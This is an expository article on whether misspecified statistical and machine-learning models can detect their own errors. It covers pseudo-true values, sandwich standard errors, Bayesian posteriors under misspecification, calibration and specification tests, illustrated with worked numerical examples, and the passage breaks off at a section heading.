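# Limits on whether a misspecified learner can detect its own ignorance

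## What is a misspecified learner, and what would it have to know to detect its ignorance?

In statistics and machine learning, a learner is *misspecified* when none of the hypotheses it can represent matches the process that produces its data. For example, a straight line cannot match a curved relationship. Misspecified learners still produce estimates of their own uncertainty, such as error bars, probabilities, or the disagreement among several models. People use these estimates to decide when to trust a prediction and when to collect more data or ask a human. Econometricians and statisticians have long argued over how useful these estimates are when the model is wrong, and machine learning researchers now do too. Roughly, a misspecified learner can often find evidence that something is wrong with it, but it usually cannot put a limit on how wrong it is without outside assumptions or data.

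### The learner and its hypotheses

A learner is a procedure that takes in data and returns a rule for making predictions. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) describes the standard set-up, in which the data are pairs of an input x and an outcome y. The learner searches a fixed set of rules, its *hypothesis class*, for one with a small average error on those pairs. We can distinguish three predictors: f\*, the best prediction anyone could make from x if they knew the true process; h\*, the best rule in the hypothesis class; and ĥ, the rule the learner returns.

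*Realizability* is the assumption that the truth, f\*, is in the class, so that h\* and f\* coincide. When the assumption fails, f\* lies outside the class and the learner is misspecified. *DEUP* (2021), a paper on predicting a model's own errors, defines misspecification the same way. Hardly any model in practical use meets the assumption exactly. The statistics notebook *Misspecification in Statistical Models* (2026) treats this as obvious and adds that wrong models are much harder to reason about than right ones.

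A model can also be wrong in a way that fitting it to data cannot expose. Armstrong (2025), in *Misspecification in Econometrics*, calls a model misspecified if the data do not follow any distribution it allows, or if the quantity it estimates does not mean what its user takes it to mean. One of Armstrong's examples is a yes-or-no trait that researchers observe for only part of a population. This could happen in a telephone survey where 600 of 1,000 people answer and 300 of them say yes. A model that treats the 600 as a random sample estimates that 50% of the population would say yes. Some combination of response rate and share of yes fits any survey result exactly, so the answers can never contradict the model. But the 50% estimate is too high if people who would say no are more likely to hang up.

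### Where the uncertainty comes from

*Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from randomness in the outcome and remains even for someone who knows the true process. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from not knowing that process. Hüllermeier and Waegeman contrast a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. A person may be at fifty-fifty on both, but can remove only the uncertainty about the word, by checking a dictionary.

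The line between the two depends on what the learner observes. Roulette looks random to a gambler, but in the 1960s Edward Thorp and Claude Shannon built a device that predicted it better than chance, and they used the device in casinos.

More data reduces epistemic uncertainty only if it is the right kind of data. This qualifies the usual textbook claim that more data would remove it. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves the point with a construction that works like a machine with two buttons. The left button lights a red or a green lamp at random. The right button always lights the same lamp, and a coin toss at the factory decided which. Even a correctly specified learner that has watched a million presses of the left button is exactly as unsure about the right one as it was at the start, but a single press of the right button removes all doubt. This uncertainty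 about the right button is epistemic because anyone who knew the factory setting would have none of it.

Epistemic uncertainty has several sources, which Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) distinguish in *Position*. A cook who wants to predict a bird's roasting time from its weight can illustrate each one.

Two birds of equal weight finish a few minutes apart in the same oven, and for the cook this variation is aleatoric. The cook's rule is a fixed number of minutes per kilo. Roasting time grows more slowly than weight, so no single figure suits both a small chicken and a large turkey. This gap between the truth and the best rule available is *approximation error*. The cook also starts from a cookbook's figure and adjusts it cautiously, so after a handful of roasts the rule still leans towards the cookbook. The same would happen to anyone who learned this way, so this is *estimation bias*.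 Ten other birds from the butcher would have led to a somewhat different figure, which is variation from the data sample. Two cooks with identical records but different first guesses may also settle on different figures, which is variation from the training procedure. In a neural network, this variation comes largely from the random seed, which fixes the starting weights and the order of the examples. Jiménez and colleagues add distribution shift, which the cook faces after moving to a house with a different oven.

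For a single numerical prediction the split is plain arithmetic. Write h̄ for the average of all the rules the learner would have produced over different data samples and different seeds. Then

f\* − ĥ = (f\* − h\*) + (h\* − h̄) + (h̄ − ĥ)

where the brackets hold, in order, the approximation error, the estimation bias, and the variation from sample and seed. Statisticians know a close relative of this as the bias-variance decomposition. Approximation error and estimation bias stay the same from one training run to the next.

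*A view on model misspecification in uncertainty quantification* (2022) finds that most practitioners leave the gap between f\* and h\* out of epistemic uncertainty, either because they think their hypothesis class is large enough or because they do not consider the matter. Epistemic uncertainty computed this way can be zero for a learner that is badly wrong.

### Do neural networks escape?

Hüllermeier and Waegeman think it is safe to assume that h\* is about equal to f\* for very flexible learners, such as neural networks, so that uncertainty about the choice of model "essentially disappears". If so, misspecification would matter mainly for less flexible models, such as linear ones.

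The mathematics behind this view comes from the universal approximation theorems, which Berzal (2026) sets out in *DL101 The Representation Capability of Neural Network Models*. In George Cybenko's version, for any continuous function on the unit cube and any tolerance ε > 0, there is a network with one hidden layer of sigmoid units whose output stays within ε of the function everywhere. The function and the tolerance are fixed first, and the network can then be as large as necessary, whereas an engineer has a network of fixed size and doesn't know the function. Andrew Barron later showed that, for functions of a certain smoothness, the average error with H hidden units is at most C/√H, where C depends on the unknown function. Reducing this bound to a tenth takes a hundred times as many units. Berzal concludes that approximation theorems give no guarantee about the size needed, whether training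 will find the right weights, or performance on new data.

Present-day language models are finite too. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) treats error due to bounded capacity as a real part of these models' total error that shrinks as the models get larger.

Even a network that could represent the truth may not learn it. Jiménez and colleagues accept that approximation error vanishes for universal approximators, but argue that estimation bias remains. Because data are finite, the designer has to *regularise* the network, which means limiting how much it fits noise, and this biases every training run in the same direction. On an artificial curve that oscillated quickly at one end, their networks missed those oscillations even though the data had almost no noise.

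Hüllermeier and Waegeman's assumption is therefore reasonable for the class of networks of every size, but it does not carry over to a single trained network. Flexibility also does not correct a parameter that means the wrong thing, since a network of any size trained on the 600 people who answered the telephone still learns about people who answer the telephone.

### How learners express uncertainty

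A *confidence interval* is a range computed from data, and its *coverage* is how often ranges built that way contain the true value. In *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) stress that coverage describes the long run of intervals, not any single one. They also stress that a 95% interval has 95% coverage only if the whole statistical model behind it is right, including its assumptions about how researchers gathered the data and chose which results to report.

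A Bayesian learner starts with a probability for each hypothesis in its class, the *prior*, and multiplies it by the probability that hypothesis gave the data. It then rescales the results to sum to one, which gives the *posterior*. The learner is confident when most of the posterior probability is on a few similar hypotheses. But the posterior sums to one even if every hypothesis in the class is false, and with enough data it typically concentrates around the best of the false ones, the pseudo-true value.

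An *ensemble* is several models trained for the same task, often the same network trained on the same data with different random seeds. People treat disagreement among the models as a sign of uncertainty.

All of these measure doubt relative to a set of assumptions, so a learner's certainty can come from how restrictive those assumptions are. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate this with a learner that sees positive and negative points in a plane and assumes that the positive ones fill a rectangle. If the rectangle's sides must be horizontal or vertical, every rectangle that fits the data includes one new point and excludes another, so the learner is certain about both. If the rectangle can also be tilted, the learner is uncertain about both points, even though the data are the same.

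### A calibrated forecaster who knows nothing

*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. For example, if a calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on certain days, it rains on 70% of them. *Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) uses a well-known example to show that calibration is not a test of knowledge. Suppose it rains on every odd day and never on an even day. A forecaster who announces 100% on odd days and 0% on even days is calibrated, and so is one who announces 50% every day, which is the *base rate*, the overall frequency of rain.

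The Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, is 0 for the forecaster who follows the alternation and 0.25 for the one who repeats the base rate. Foster and Hart split it into a calibration score and a refinement score. The refinement score measures how much the weather varies among days with the same forecast. The base-rate forecaster scores 0 on calibration and 0.25 on refinement. A forecaster who announced 75% on odd days and 25% on even days would score 0 on refinement but 1/16 on calibration.

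The base-rate forecaster is also a misspecified learner, because its hypothesis class contains only constant probabilities and the truth lies outside that class. Even so, its calibration over all days will always look good. Similarly, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues note that a language predictor would be fully calibrated if it ignored the preceding text and always gave each word its overall frequency. They also show that a calibrated predictor's average stated uncertainty equals the aleatoric part plus the information in the input that the prediction leaves out. The rain forecaster says 50% every day, which is one bit of uncertainty. The date determines the weather, so the aleatoric part is zero and the entire bit is ignorance. If rain were a coin toss, the same forecast would have the same calibration score and would be the best possible one.

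Calibration is still useful. In *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, Höltgen (2026) locates its value in predicting how many events will occur, without identifying which. In Höltgen's umbrella example, a person loses 1 by carrying an umbrella on a dry day and 3 by getting caught in the rain without one. Someone who relies on the 50% forecast carries the umbrella every day and expects to lose 0.5 a day on average, which is exactly what they lose. With the sharper forecast, they would lose nothing. The base rate is good enough for budgeting the total loss, but it can't tell them whether it will rain on a particular day.

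### Noticing, locating, bounding

"Detecting one's own ignorance" runs together three tasks that differ a good deal in difficulty.

*Noticing* means finding out that the model is wrong somewhere. The cook can notice this when dinners come out badly more often than chance would explain. Statisticians use goodness-of-fit tests, which measure how surprising the data would be if the model were true. Passing such a test proves little. *Unknown Unknowns* (2026), on machine learning in physics, describes models that fit well overall but have hidden faults, because different errors can produce the same data. It also describes the opposite case, a real discrepancy that doesn't significantly affect the quantity of interest. For example, a cook's roasting rule can be wrong in general but still produce good dinners if the cook only roasts four-kilo birds.

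*Locating* means finding out where the fault lies. Greenland and colleagues warn that a very small P value (the probability of data at least this surprising if every assumption held) does not identify the false assumption. Locating the fault takes tests for particular faults. *Tests for model misspecification in simulation-based inference* (2024), on models fitted by simulating data, includes an analysis that uses 300 tests for local distortions and 3 for the overall fit. For logistic models of risk, *One Goodness-of-Fit Test Is Not Enough* (2026) proves that a procedure can identify the kind of misfit present with probability approaching one as data accumulate, provided the misfit overlaps with one of the kinds under test. The cook goes back over the records and sees that small birds came out underdone and large ones dry.

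*Bounding* means limiting how wrong the answer can be, including where there are no data. Armstrong describes the usual approach as enlarging the original model until its user is willing to defend it as containing the truth. In Peter Huber's 1964 version, up to a fraction M of the observations may come from any distribution, and the analyst has to state M before starting.

Suppose the heaviest bird in the cook's records weighed 8 kilos and took 240 minutes, and the next one weighs 10. The records alone set no limit on its roasting time, so any limit has to come from assumptions about birds heavier than the cook has ever roasted. If a heavier bird never cooks faster, and the minutes per kilo never rise with weight, the 10-kilo bird will take between 240 and 300 minutes, give or take the few minutes by which similar birds differ.

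## What do standard errors and Bayesian posteriors measure when the model is wrong?

Standard errors and posteriors usually shrink as data accumulate, whether or not the model is right. When the model is wrong, they measure uncertainty about the value the estimate is converging to, which can be far from the truth. For example, suppose that y equals x² plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, and that x is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1. An analyst who doesn't know this collects 10,000 points and fits a straight line by *least squares*, which picks the line with the smallest average squared gap between its predictions and the observed y.

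The true curve is a U centred on zero, so the best line is flat, and its height is the average of x², which is 1/3. At x = 0 the line predicts about 0.333, while the true average of y is 0. The standard error of the prediction is about 0.003, so the prediction is more than a hundred standard errors from the truth.

### The value a wrong model settles on

More data will not bend the line. It converges to y = 1/3, which is the h\* of the previous section, the best rule in the hypothesis class. Statisticians call such a limit the *pseudo-true value*. For models that assign probabilities to data, they define it through the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

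D(θ) = E[log p₀(Y) − log p(Y | θ)]

Here p₀ is the true probability density, p(Y | θ) is the model's density when its parameter is θ, and E averages over data from the true process. D is zero if the two densities match and positive otherwise. *Maximum likelihood*, the standard way to fit such a model, picks the θ that gives the observed data the highest probability. With enough data, this θ maximises E[log p(Y | θ)]. It also minimises D, because the p₀ term does not depend on θ. The minimiser, θ\*, is called the pseudo-true value. Peter Huber proved the main large-sample results in 1967, and a 1982 paper by Halbert White brought them into econometrics. Battey and Reid (2024) credit David Cox with a similar result.

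If the analyst's model is a line a + bx plus normal noise of constant size, minimising D means minimising the average squared gap, which works out as

a² − 2a/3 + b²/3 + 0.21

This is smallest at a = 1/3 and b = 0, where it equals 0.099. An analyst who also estimates the size of the noise will therefore get √0.099, or 0.314, about three times the true value. The model has no term for curvature, so the fit counts the curvature as noise. In the previous section's terms, approximation error is reported as aleatoric uncertainty.

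The pseudo-true value also depends on where the x values fall and on the choice of estimator, neither of which changes the true curve. Buja, Brown and colleagues (2019) stress the dependence on x in *Models as Approximations I*. If x ran from 0 to 1 instead, the best line through the same curve would be y = x − 1/6, with a slope of one instead of zero. To see the effect of the estimator, suppose the analyst weights each point by x² because the outer points seem more important. If the truth were a straight line, the weights would affect only the precision of the estimate, but here they raise the flat line from 0.333 to 0.6. Andrews, Chen and Tecchio (2026) write in *The purpose of an estimator is what it does* that under misspecification neither weighted nor unweighted least squares is more efficient, because "the two simply estimate different things."

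### The standard error and the sandwich

A standard error is the standard deviation of an estimate over imagined repetitions of the study. For maximum likelihood with a single parameter, the formula takes only a few steps to derive. The *score* of an observation is the derivative of log p(y | θ) with respect to θ, and the maximum likelihood estimate θ̂ is the value at which the average score in the sample is zero. Near θ\* the average score falls with θ along roughly a straight line of slope −A, where A is the expected curvature of the log-likelihood (minus its second derivative). So

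θ̂ − θ\* ≈ A⁻¹ × (average score at θ\*)

The average score at θ\* varies around zero from sample to sample with variance B/n, where B is the variance of a single observation's score and n is the number of observations. Hence

variance of θ̂ ≈ A⁻¹BA⁻¹/n

This is the *sandwich covariance*, named for the position of B between two copies of A⁻¹. With several parameters, A and B are matrices and the formula has the same form. The covariance describes variation around θ\*, and its formula does not include the true value of the quantity the analyst cares about.

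Textbooks usually give the simpler formula A⁻¹/n, which is correct when A and B are equal. In a correct model they are equal because probabilities sum to one. Write p for the model's density and s for the score, so that the derivative of p is p·s. Since ∫p = 1 for every θ, differentiating once gives ∫p·s = 0, and differentiating again gives

∫p·s² + ∫p·s′ = 0

If the data come from p, the first integral is the variance of the score, B, and the second is −A, so B = A. If the data come from some other distribution, both averages are over that distribution instead, and they need not cancel.

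White showed how to estimate the sandwich for linear regression from the squared residuals, the squared gaps between the fitted line and the data. Each squared residual is a poor estimate of the variance at its own point, but the formula averages over all of them, so the result is reliable in large samples. Most users know the resulting standard errors as "robust standard errors".

In the straight-line example, the usual formula gives the slope a standard error of 0.0054, and the sandwich formula gives 0.0067. The usual formula applies the average squared gap of 0.099 across the whole range, but the gaps between curve and line are largest at the two ends, where points affect the slope most. A 95% interval from the usual formula would contain the pseudo-true slope in about 89% of samples, and the sandwich interval would contain it in 95%. The prediction at x = 0 is the average height of the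 data, so every point counts equally and only the average squared gap matters. Both formulas therefore give a standard error of 0.0031 there, although the prediction is off by 0.333.

Hardly any of the slope's variation comes from the noise in y. Without that noise, the slope's standard error would still be 0.0065. Buja and colleagues explain that the slope varies from sample to sample because the x values are random and the true relationship is curved. A sample that happens to include more points near 1 than near −1 produces a line that tilts upwards.

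One could instead hold the 10,000 x values fixed and redraw only the noise. The target then becomes the best line through the curve at those points, and the standard error at x = 0 drops to 0.001. Abadie, Imbens and Zheng derive a variance for this target and find that in misspecified models it is generally smaller than White's. An analyst who accepts that the model is wrong therefore still has to choose which pseudo-true value to estimate before computing a standard error.

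The differences can be large in real data too. Buja and colleagues regressed the number of homeless people in 505 Los Angeles census tracts on features of each tract. For the percentage of industrial property, the standard error rose from 0.321 under the usual formula to 0.592 under the sandwich, which made an apparently clear association unconvincing. For median income it fell from 0.187 to 0.108, so the sandwich does not always give the more cautious estimate.

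### What a posterior concentrates on

The posterior of a misspecified model also converges to the hypothesis with the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence from the truth. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, credit this result to Robert Berk's papers of 1966 and 1970.

Bayes' rule only compares hypotheses with each other, so enormous odds in favour of one are no evidence that it is accurate. Suppose a learner knows that the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 and compares two flat lines, one at 1/3 and one at 0.30. Each data point adds on average 0.056 to the log odds in favour of the line at 1/3. After 10,000 points the total is about 556, or odds of roughly 10²⁴¹ to one, yet both lines are wrong by at least 0.3 at x = 0.

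When two hypotheses tie for the smallest divergence, chance determines which one the learner becomes almost certain of. Suppose a coin is fair, but the learner assumes it lands heads either a quarter or three quarters of the time. Starting from even odds, the posterior odds for three quarters are 3ᵈ, where d is the number of heads minus the number of tails. After 10,000 tosses, d is typically around 100 in one direction or the other, so the odds are around 10⁴⁸ to one in favor of one hypothesis. Another learner watching a different 10,000 tosses of the same coin may be just as certain of the other.

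When the model is correct and reasonably smooth, the posterior is approximately normal with enough data, centred on the maximum likelihood estimate, with variance A⁻¹/n (the Bernstein–von Mises theorem). The estimate has the same variance over repeated samples, so a 95% *credible interval*, a range holding 95% of the posterior probability, is also a 95% confidence interval. Kleijn and van der Vaart proved that in a misspecified model the posterior is still approximately normal with variance A⁻¹/n, even though the estimate's variance over repeated samples is now the sandwich variance. The credible interval is still centred correctly for a confidence interval for θ\*, but its width is generally wrong. *Bernstein–von Mises theorem and misspecified models* (Bochkina, 2022) reviews the conditions under which such results hold.

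When the model is wrong, a credible interval can be too narrow or too wide by any factor. In Kleijn and van der Vaart's example, the model estimates the mean of the data and is correct except that it fixes the variance at 1, while the real variance is σ². If σ is 10, a 95% credible interval contains the true mean in about 16% of samples, and if σ is 0.5, it does so in more than 99.9%. Collecting more data changes neither figure, because the interval's width and the estimate's real variation shrink at the same rate.

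The straight line behaves similarly if the learner takes the noise as known. For the height of the line at x = 0, A is 1/0.1² = 100 and B is 0.099/0.1⁴, or about 989. With 10,000 points and little prior information, the posterior standard deviation is √(1/(100n)) = 0.001, but the estimate's actual standard deviation across samples is 0.0031. A 95% credible interval contains the pseudo-true height of 1/3 only about 47% of the time and practically never contains the true value of zero. However, 0.001 is the right standard deviation for the target that Abadie and colleagues study, in which the x values stay fixed. If the learner has to estimate the noise as well, the posterior standard deviation at x = 0 rises to 0.0031, because the curvature then counts as noise.

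Many large Bayesian models use variational inference, which replaces the exact posterior with the closest member of a simpler family. Wang and Blei (2019), in *Variational Bayes under Model Misspecification*, proved that these approximations also centre on the value with the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence.

The problem Kleijn and van der Vaart describe is the posterior's width, so an obvious repair is to change it. Müller (2013), in *Risk of Bayesian Inference in Misspecified Models, and the Sandwich Covariance Matrix*, proposed replacing the posterior with an artificial one, a normal distribution centred on the maximum likelihood estimate with the sandwich as its variance. In large samples this generally lowers *risk*, the average loss from decisions over repeated samples, when the loss depends on the pseudo-true value. For the straight line, the artificial posterior at x = 0 would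 have a standard deviation of 0.0031 instead of 0.001, and its 95% interval would contain the value 1/3 in about 95% of samples. But the posterior would still be centred more than a hundred standard deviations from zero, so the repair would be practically no help to anyone who needs to know y at x = 0.

The table shows what happens to each figure as the sample grows.

| | 100 points | 10,000 points | 1,000,000 points |
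|---|---|---|---|
| Slope, usual standard error | 0.054 | 0.0054 | 0.00054 |
| Slope, sandwich | 0.067 | 0.0067 | 0.00067 |
| At x = 0, both formulas | 0.031 | 0.0031 | 0.00031 |
| At x = 0, posterior with noise taken as known | 0.010 | 0.0010 | 0.00010 |
| At x = 0, distance from best line to truth | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |

### An effect that does not exist

A plot of the U-shaped data would show that a flat line fits badly, but similar errors are harder to spot in research designs that economists commonly use. In a *regression discontinuity*, who receives a treatment depends on a cutoff. For example, a university might award scholarships to every applicant above a certain test score. Applicants just above and just below the cutoff should be nearly alike, so a jump in later earnings at the cutoff estimates the scholarship's effect. A simple way to measure the jump is to fit a straight line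 on each side and take the gap between the two lines at the cutoff.

Armstrong simulated data for this design from a smooth curve with no jump, so the true effect was zero. The two straight lines can't follow the curve's bend, so they don't meet at the cutoff. The estimated effect was 0.39 with a standard error of 0.096, giving a 95% interval of roughly 0.20 to 0.58. Most readers would take an estimate four standard errors from zero as strong evidence that the treatment works.

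The gap would persist in a larger sample because the pseudo-true value is itself positive. A larger study would find the same nonexistent effect with more confidence, and the sandwich standard error would only describe more accurately how the estimate varies around that value. Armstrong uses the simulation to test a common defence of wrong models, that they are approximations whose conclusions should be roughly right, and the defence fails badly in this case. An honest confidence interval would have to allow for bias as well as sampling variation, which requires an assumption about how sharply the curve can bend.

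### Is the pseudo-true value worth estimating?

The statistician David Freedman argued in *On the So-Called “Huber Sandwich Estimator” and “Robust Standard Errors”* (2006, reprinted 2009) that the sandwich estimator mostly solves the wrong problem. If the model is nearly correct, so are the usual standard errors, and the sandwich adds little. If the model is seriously wrong, the sandwich may fix the variance, but it "ignores bias", and the parameters "are likely to be meaningless–except perhaps as descriptive statistics."

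The flat line at x = 0 and the regression discontinuity both support this. But the dilemma leaves out a common case, in which the model is right about averages and wrong about noise. In Kleijn and van der Vaart's example, the pseudo-true mean is the true mean, and only the reported uncertainty is wrong, by a factor of ten if σ is 10. The sandwich corrects exactly that error. The objection is strongest for the models Freedman was mainly concerned with, those with outcomes that are either 0 or 1, because this case hardly arises there. An outcome that equals 1 with probability q has variance q(1 − q), so for independent observations a model that gets the probabilities right also gets the variances right.

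Political scientists have debated what it means when the usual and robust standard errors disagree. King and Roberts (2015) treat the disagreement as a warning that the model is wrong and needs fixing. Aronow (2016), in *A Note on "How Robust Standard Errors Expose Methodological Problems"*, answered that a researcher who uses least squares need not have assumed equal noise everywhere, so the disagreement may not contradict anything the researcher assumed. Gelman, in *A debate about robust standard errors* (2017), would skip the correction and model the unequal variances directly. Agreement between the two standard errors does not guarantee that the model is right. In the straight-line example, they agree at x = 0, but the prediction there is badly wrong.

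Buja and colleagues defend the pseudo-true value more directly. A best linear approximation to the relationship between x and y exists for almost any joint distribution, even when the relationship is curved. An analyst can therefore openly present the slope as a summary of a relationship that may not be linear, and the sandwich estimator gives a valid standard error for it.

The summary is sometimes enough to make a decision. Suppose researchers assigned the dose x at random. Andrews, Chen and Tecchio describe Shlomo Yitzhaki's result that the least-squares slope is then a weighted average of the effects of small increases in dose. In the straight-line example, these effects are positive for people with x above zero and negative for people with x below zero, and they average to zero. A health ministry that can only raise everyone's dose by the same small amount would correctly learn from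 the flat line that the average outcome will barely change. But the line would mislead a doctor with a patient at x = 0.8, where y rises by 1.6 per unit of dose.

Results like Yitzhaki's hold only under certain conditions. Armstrong notes that when a regression includes control variables, the weighted-average interpretation requires the model to correctly describe either how the controls affect the outcome or how they predict the treatment. Andrews, Chen and Tecchio list several popular methods, including some standard ways of comparing regions before and after a policy, that can fail to recover any average with positive weights. With negative weights, a treatment that helps everyone could appear harmful.

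Some of the conditions also cannot be checked with the data. Andrews, Chen and Tecchio call a model *statistically* misspecified if it cannot produce the observed data. A model that fits the data but gets the quantity of interest wrong, as can happen in the telephone survey, is only *econometrically* misspecified. If a hidden trait influenced who received which dose, the slope could fail to measure the dose's causal effect without any sign of this in the data.

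Andrews, Barnhard and Carlson (2026), in *True and Pseudo-True Parameters*, ask when a Bayesian decision-maker would be justified in acting as if the pseudo-true value were the true one. They remove sampling error by supposing that the analyst knows the distribution of the data exactly. For the U-shaped curve, the analyst might know that the average of y is 1 at x = −1 and x = 1, and 0.25 at x = −½ and x = ½, and want to know the average at x = 0, where there are no data. The line that best fits the four averages is flat, at 0.625.

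An analyst who places no limit on how far the truth can depart from a line has learned nothing about x = 0, since any value there is compatible with the four averages. Taking 0.625 as the answer amounts to assuming that the departure is as small as the data allow. Andrews, Barnhard and Carlson find priors for which the posterior does concentrate on the pseudo-true value, but they make the expected departure vanishingly small and large departures extremely rare. The concentration is also fragile. If the analyst gives even a one-in-a-million weight to a second prior that allows departures of every size, the posterior spreads out again. The four averages visibly fail to lie on a line, which is so improbable under the original prior that almost all the weight moves to the second.

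They do find one link between the two values. If the analyst's prior treats departures in every direction as equally likely, they can construct an interval around the pseudo-true value that widens as the misfit visible in the data grows. With the four averages weighted equally, the squared misfits sum to 0.5625, and the 95% interval at x = 0 is 0.625 ± 1.14, or about −0.52 to 1.77, which contains the true value of zero. The 95% is an average over all the possibilities the prior allows, so it holds only for someone who accepts that prior. The method also needs more facts than parameters. With only two averages, a line would fit perfectly, leaving no misfit from which to compute a width, and the telephone survey leaves none either.

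## Can the data show how wrong the model is?

Data can often set a lower bound on how wrong a model is, but in the settings that econometricians have studied most, data alone cannot set an upper bound. An analyst who wants a confidence interval that allows for misspecification has to assume an upper bound, and a higher one makes the interval wider even if the data are the same.

### What specification tests compare

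A *specification test* checks the data for something that must hold if the model is right. White's information matrix test, as described in *Specification tests for non-Gaussian ML estimators* (2021), compares the curvature A with the score variance B, which are equal in a correct model. For the slope of the flat line through the U-shaped curve, B is about 1.5 times A. With 10,000 points, chance would almost never produce such a gap in a correct model, so the test would reject the straight line. A similar Bayesian tool, the posterior predictive check, compares the observed data with data simulated from the fitted model.

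A Hausman test compares two estimates that should agree if the model is right. On the U-shaped data, ordinary least squares put the line at 0.333 and weighted least squares put it at 0.6. In a large sample, the estimates would not differ this much if the true relationship were a straight line.

The *test of overidentifying restrictions*, or J-test, applies when a model has to match more facts than it has adjustable parameters. In the last example of the previous section, a straight line, which has two parameters, had to match four averages, which were 1 at x = −1 and x = 1, and 0.25 at x = −½ and x = ½. The best line misses each average by 0.375. If each average has a standard error of 0.1, the J-statistic is the sum of the four squared misses divided by 0.1², or about 56. If the truth were a line, J would exceed 6 in 5% of samples.

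With only two averages, the line would fit perfectly and J would be zero whatever the truth was. Econometricians call a model with as many parameters as facts *just-identified*, and such a model usually leaves nothing to test. The telephone survey is another example. But Andrews, Chen and Tecchio found eight papers whose just-identified models could not match their facts exactly for any parameter values.

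A large J does not limit the error either. Andrews, Chen and Tecchio proved that, for small misspecification and large samples, √J measures how far an analyst can move the estimate by weighting the facts differently, for a given loss of precision. In the example, using only the two inner averages gives an estimated height of 0.25 at x = 0, and using only the two outer ones gives 1. Both estimates have a standard error of 0.07, compared with 0.05 for the best line. The true height, 0, is outside the range from 0.25 to 1.

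Even a model with many testable implications can have the kind of undetectable fault described in the previous section. In an example from Andrews, Chen and Tecchio, the dose is random except that everyone on one side of the median response gets zero, so the data cannot show how those people would respond to treatment.

Economists rarely report formal tests of misspecification. Andrews, Chen and Tecchio found 22 papers with overidentified models in the *American Economic Review* from 2020 to 2024, and only three reported a J-test or its statistic. In *Discussion*, Kaido suggests this is partly because the tests can indicate that a model is wrong but offer little guidance on how to fix it. Kaido also cites work by Andrews and Kwon in which existing tests often missed mild misspecification that seriously distorted the conclusions.

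A *placebo test* estimates an effect where there should be none. In the scholarship example, the analyst could look for jumps in earnings at test scores where nothing changes. A clear jump at such a score shows that the method produces false effects. But finding none does not limit the error at the real cutoff, because the curve may bend more sharply there than elsewhere.

A placebo test can support a stronger conclusion if the analyst assumes that the university chose the cutoff at random, though few universities do. Armstrong describes a method by Ganong and Jäger that ranks the estimate at the real cutoff among the estimates at placebo cutoffs. Suppose the university was equally likely to choose any of 20 scores. If the scholarship had no effect, the real cutoff would have a 1 in 20 chance of showing the largest jump.

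### A lower limit but no upper limit

*Optimal inference in a class of regression models* (Armstrong and Kolesár, 2017) estimates a lower limit on misspecification from 6,558 US House elections. It uses these elections to study how much a party gains in the next election by narrowly winning the last one. The original model fits a straight line on each side of a tied vote. The expanded model lets the true curve depart from its line by up to Cx² percentage points when the winning margin is x points, so C is the misspecification bound, M.

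One test measured how far the average result in a group of 200 elections was from a straight line between the averages of the two neighbouring groups of 200. Among elections that the Democrats had lost, the estimated lower bound on C was 0.017. If C is 0.017, the line can be wrong by 1.7 points at a margin of 10.

The estimated minimum for C was enough to cast doubt on a standard interval. A popular procedure, which uses the data to decide how many elections to include, estimated the advantage at 7.99 ± 1.71 points. Armstrong and Kolesár calculated that such an interval has at least 90% coverage only if C is at most 0.0018, about a tenth of their estimated minimum.

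The same method cannot produce an upper limit. Donoho (1988) explained the general pattern in *One-Sided Inference about Functionals of a Density*. A sample can support the claim that a distribution has at least three modes, or peaks, but not that it has at most three, because every distribution has close neighbours with extra peaks too small to detect. Similarly, adding a tiny, sharp wiggle to a curve that fits the data raises C while leaving the fit almost as good, and there is no limit to how sharp the wiggle can be.

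The problem arises even for a simple average. *On Local Inference for Functionals of Ill-Posed Inverse Problems* (2026) traces such impossibility results to a 1956 paper by Bahadur and Savage, who showed that no useful interval for a mean is valid for every possible distribution. Suppose one person in 100,000 has an extra income of 10 million. This raises the mean by 100, but 99% of random samples of 1,000 people will include none of these people. Those samples look the same whether or not such people exist, even if their extra income is a billion and raises the mean by 10,000.

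### A flat line and a bump

Comparing two curves shows why this matters for confidence intervals. Suppose an analyst has 1,000 observations spread evenly between x = 0 and x = 1, each with noise of standard deviation 1, and wants to know the height of the curve at x = 0.5. The curve is either zero everywhere or zero except for a triangular bump centred on 0.5, which rises with slope C over a distance h to a peak of Ch, then falls at the same rate.

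How well the data can tell these curves apart depends on the sum of the squared gaps between them at the 1,000 points:

S ≈ 1000 × 2C²h³/3

The best possible test multiplies each observation by the height of the bump at that point and adds up the results. Scaled to a standard deviation of 1, this sum averages 0 if the curve is flat and √S if the bump is there. With a false alarm rate of 5%, the test reports a bump when the scaled sum exceeds 1.645. It therefore detects a real bump with probability Φ(√S − 1.645), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

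If C is 10, S equals 1 for a bump with h = 0.0247 and a peak of about 0.25. The test detects this bump only 26% of the time, even though it is designed for a bump of exactly this shape and location. An equally hard-to-detect bump has a peak of only about 0.11 if C is 1, because it has to be wider for its height, and about 0.53 if C is 100. At a slope of 2,000, a spike of height 1 would fit between two neighbouring points without changing any observation.

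If a method produces intervals with 95% coverage for both curves when C is 10, we can use it to test for the bump by rejecting the bump whenever the interval leaves out 0.25. This test wrongly rejects a real bump at most 5% of the time, so it can correctly reject the bump at most 26% of the time when the curve is flat. The interval must therefore contain 0.25 at least 74% of the time when the curve is flat. By the same argument, if the analyst also allows for a dip, the interval for a flat curve must also contain −0.25 at least 74% of the time.

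Repeating the argument for bumps of every height gives a minimum average width for the intervals. If the method has 95% coverage for all curves with slopes up to 10, its intervals must average at least ±0.33 when the true curve is flat. Someone who knew the curve was flat could average all 1,000 observations and report ±0.06.

### Why the interval cannot adapt

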